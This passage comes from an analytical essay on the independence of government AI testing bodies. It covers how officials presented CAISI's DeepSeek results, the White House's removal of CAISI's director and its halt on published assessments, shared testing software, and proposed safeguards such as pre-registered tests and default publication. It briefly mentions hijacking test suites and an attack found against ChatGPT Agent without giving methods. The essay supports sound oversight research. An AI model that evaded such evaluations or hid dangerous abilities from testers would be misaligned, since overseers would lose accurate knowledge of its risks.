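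CAISI's own summary was less careful about cost. One heading states that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the evidence under it covers only one American model, which cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best and performed about as well. Like some key judgements in the Iraq Estimate, the heading is firmer than the text it summarises.

The summary's main figure for performance is also ambiguous. The best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than DeepSeek's best in the areas with the largest gap. If DeepSeek solved 50 tasks in 100, this could mean that the American model solved just over 60 or just over 70.

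Tom's Hardware objected that the centre had not tested DeepSeek's new V3.2 model. This is a weak criticism of the testers, because DeepSeek had released an experimental V3.2 only the day before the report appeared. It is a stronger criticism of Lutnick, who was making a claim about how American AI compared with its rivals at that moment.

The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* highlighted the description of Chinese models as "adversary AI". Lutnick had already used the word "adversary" in the remit he gave the centre in June. The remit may also have influenced the choice of questions. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, but its summary mentions no similar test for narratives that favour the American government.

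The distortion was in how Lutnick presented the results, and perhaps in what his department asked the centre to measure. Nothing shows that he changed a measurement. Rivalry with China can also distort how officials judge both countries' models, since an official who wants American companies to win has reason to welcome alarming findings about Chinese models and reassuring findings about American ones.

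### How the White House took control of the American centre

The pressure became more direct in 2026. In April CAISI chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described this as a change of plan. Chris Fall replaced Burns but resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job alongside his own.

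In May the White House told CAISI to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while officials finished the executive order, according to Hindustan Times. The order to stop publishing assessments came in June, when the White House also issued a national security memo that mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

Trump's June order gave other agencies work similar to the centre's. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

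Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. No altered finding has come to light, but officials did stop publishing the centre's assessments. A wish to please the industry is a weak explanation for that decision, because OpenAI had lobbied for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Hindustan Times described a struggle inside the administration, in which some officials resented the National Cyber Director's growing influence over testing. Bureaucratic rivalry and real concern about secrecy explain the decision at least as well.

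OpenAI's support creates a different problem, because a testing body that needs a developer's help to defend its budget has a reason not to offend that developer. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI risks.

Politics could also produce a false alarm. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Engadget that an administration could use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons, and that an opaque testing process would make this possible. The government's quarrel with Anthropic makes this worry plausible. But CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision to impose temporary export controls on Anthropic's models, so if politics affected that decision, officials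 did not need to distort a test result.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems behave as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also promised to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

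The Accord left CAISI's role unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what government testing was for if companies were being encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Private auditors could add useful independent checks, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can limit what the auditor sees or hire a different one. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the promises.

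On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its stated task is to coordinate government efforts to keep America ahead in AI. None of the four leaders Trump named comes from the Commerce Department, which runs the testing centre. The Force has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's proper role. It will also review how companies and agencies report hacks and other AI incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

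Clayton's two jobs could conflict, because as intelligence chief he has to tell the President about dangers, including ones that might justify slowing down, while as head of the Force he has to help America stay ahead. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", so an official who brings him one knows it may be unwelcome. The British dossier on Iraq similarly combined assessment with advocacy, but Clayton has not yet published an assessment that anyone could check for bias.

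Supporters of the testing centre's informal reporting to the White House hope it will make the centre more prominent, which is reasonable because its results had little influence before. But the British institute has influence and also publishes reports, so a testing body does not have to choose between them.

### Do the testers think alike?

Outsiders cannot see whether groupthink in Janis's sense occurs inside a testing body, but they can see that the people who test AI often come from the same few places:

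- Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded the research group from which METR later grew. He became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.
- The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead research. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI.
- Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

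Nothing suggests that any of them slanted a finding. The state needs such people, because testers who do not know how developers build and train models will probably not bring out the models' full abilities. But testers with similar training may worry about the same dangers and overlook the same alternatives. Hopes of a later job at a laboratory could make testers more lenient or harsher, since a laboratory might value a tester who had found serious flaws in its models. Burns's removal shows that past employment can also be a political liability. If governments exclude everyone who has worked for a leading laboratory, they will lose much of the expertise they need.

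The institutes also share tools. The British institute gives away a program called Inspect for running tests on models. In early 2025 the American institute adapted AgentDojo, an academic set of hijacking tests, to run in Inspect. Shared software makes results easier to compare and repeat, but a hidden fault in it could mislead both institutes.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this could weaken their agreement. Suppose each institute has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is

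0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a fault in the shared software makes both miss it, and that otherwise each has an 11.1 per cent chance of missing it independently. Each institute alone still misses 20 per cent of the time, but the chance that both do is

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.111²) = 0.111,

or about 11 per cent. Two clean results are still more reassuring than one, but much less than they would be from separate methods.

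A joint test, such as the one the British and American bodies ran on an unreleased model, gives even less independent confirmation because it produces a single set of results. But it lets two teams look for mistakes in the same work. The institutes could get both benefits by first testing a model separately and writing down their conclusions, and only then comparing them.

Testers also face more open disagreement than the Iraq analysts did. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's abilities, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation. Other critics, such as Kapoor, complain that tests miss dangerous behaviour. Such disagreement makes it harder for a consensus to go unexamined, provided that critics can read the evidence. Since June 2026 they have been unable to read the evidence for the American centre's new model assessments.

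### Safeguards for independence

Burns lost his post after four days. A law that gave the director a fixed term of several years, and allowed dismissal only for misconduct or inability to do the job, would have made it harder to remove him. Courts in the United States might strike down such a law, because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited Congress's power to protect executive officials from dismissal. The law also would not stop a government from cutting the agency's budget or moving its work to another agency.

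The Butler Review wanted the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee to be someone in their last post, with nothing left to gain from ministers. This would be difficult to apply to AI testing, because many of the best specialists are young and will need another job. Requiring staff who leave a testing body to wait before joining a company it tested would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also discourage applicants unless the government paid them while they waited.

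The right to publish would address the most serious restriction documented so far. In his June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure, but argued that published findings helped other researchers and exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. The law could go further by requiring the centre to publish its conclusions and their limits by default, while keeping dangerous details secret. If officials withheld a report, they would have to disclose that it existed and give a reason.

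This rule matters because officials can mislead the public by choosing among accurate reports. Suppose a body tests ten models and finds serious weaknesses in five. If officials release only the other five reports, everything published may be true, but readers will conclude that none of the models has a serious problem. A list of all the tests would show that half the results were missing.

Recording dissent would help when testers disagree about what a result means. One tester might think that three successes in ten attempts justify a warning to companies, while another thinks the simulation was too easy. A minister should see both views, as readers of the American Estimate did and readers of JIC papers did not. But an official who dislikes the main finding can quote the dissent to dismiss that finding. Recording dissent also does little to correct a belief that everyone shares, such as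 the agencies' belief that Iraq had chemical weapons.

Testers can protect themselves against some of their own biases by writing down the tests, the measures and the meaning of each possible result before they begin. Otherwise they may emphasise whichever result suits them. Suppose two models are equally good, and each of 19 separate benchmarks has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a clear difference. The chance of at least one such result is

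1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 0.62,

or 62 per cent. An official looking for a headline could probably find one. This does not explain the DeepSeek results, because the American lead appeared on almost every benchmark, but it could matter in a closer contest.

An outside auditor could hold a copy of the plan so that nobody could quietly change it. The White House has not published its testing framework, so the public cannot tell whether it requires anything like this.

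Testers also need freedom to pursue unexpected findings. No plan could have specified the combined attack on ChatGPT Agent that CAISI's staff eventually found. A report can allow for such discoveries by separating the planned tests from later ones and stating how many attempts failed.
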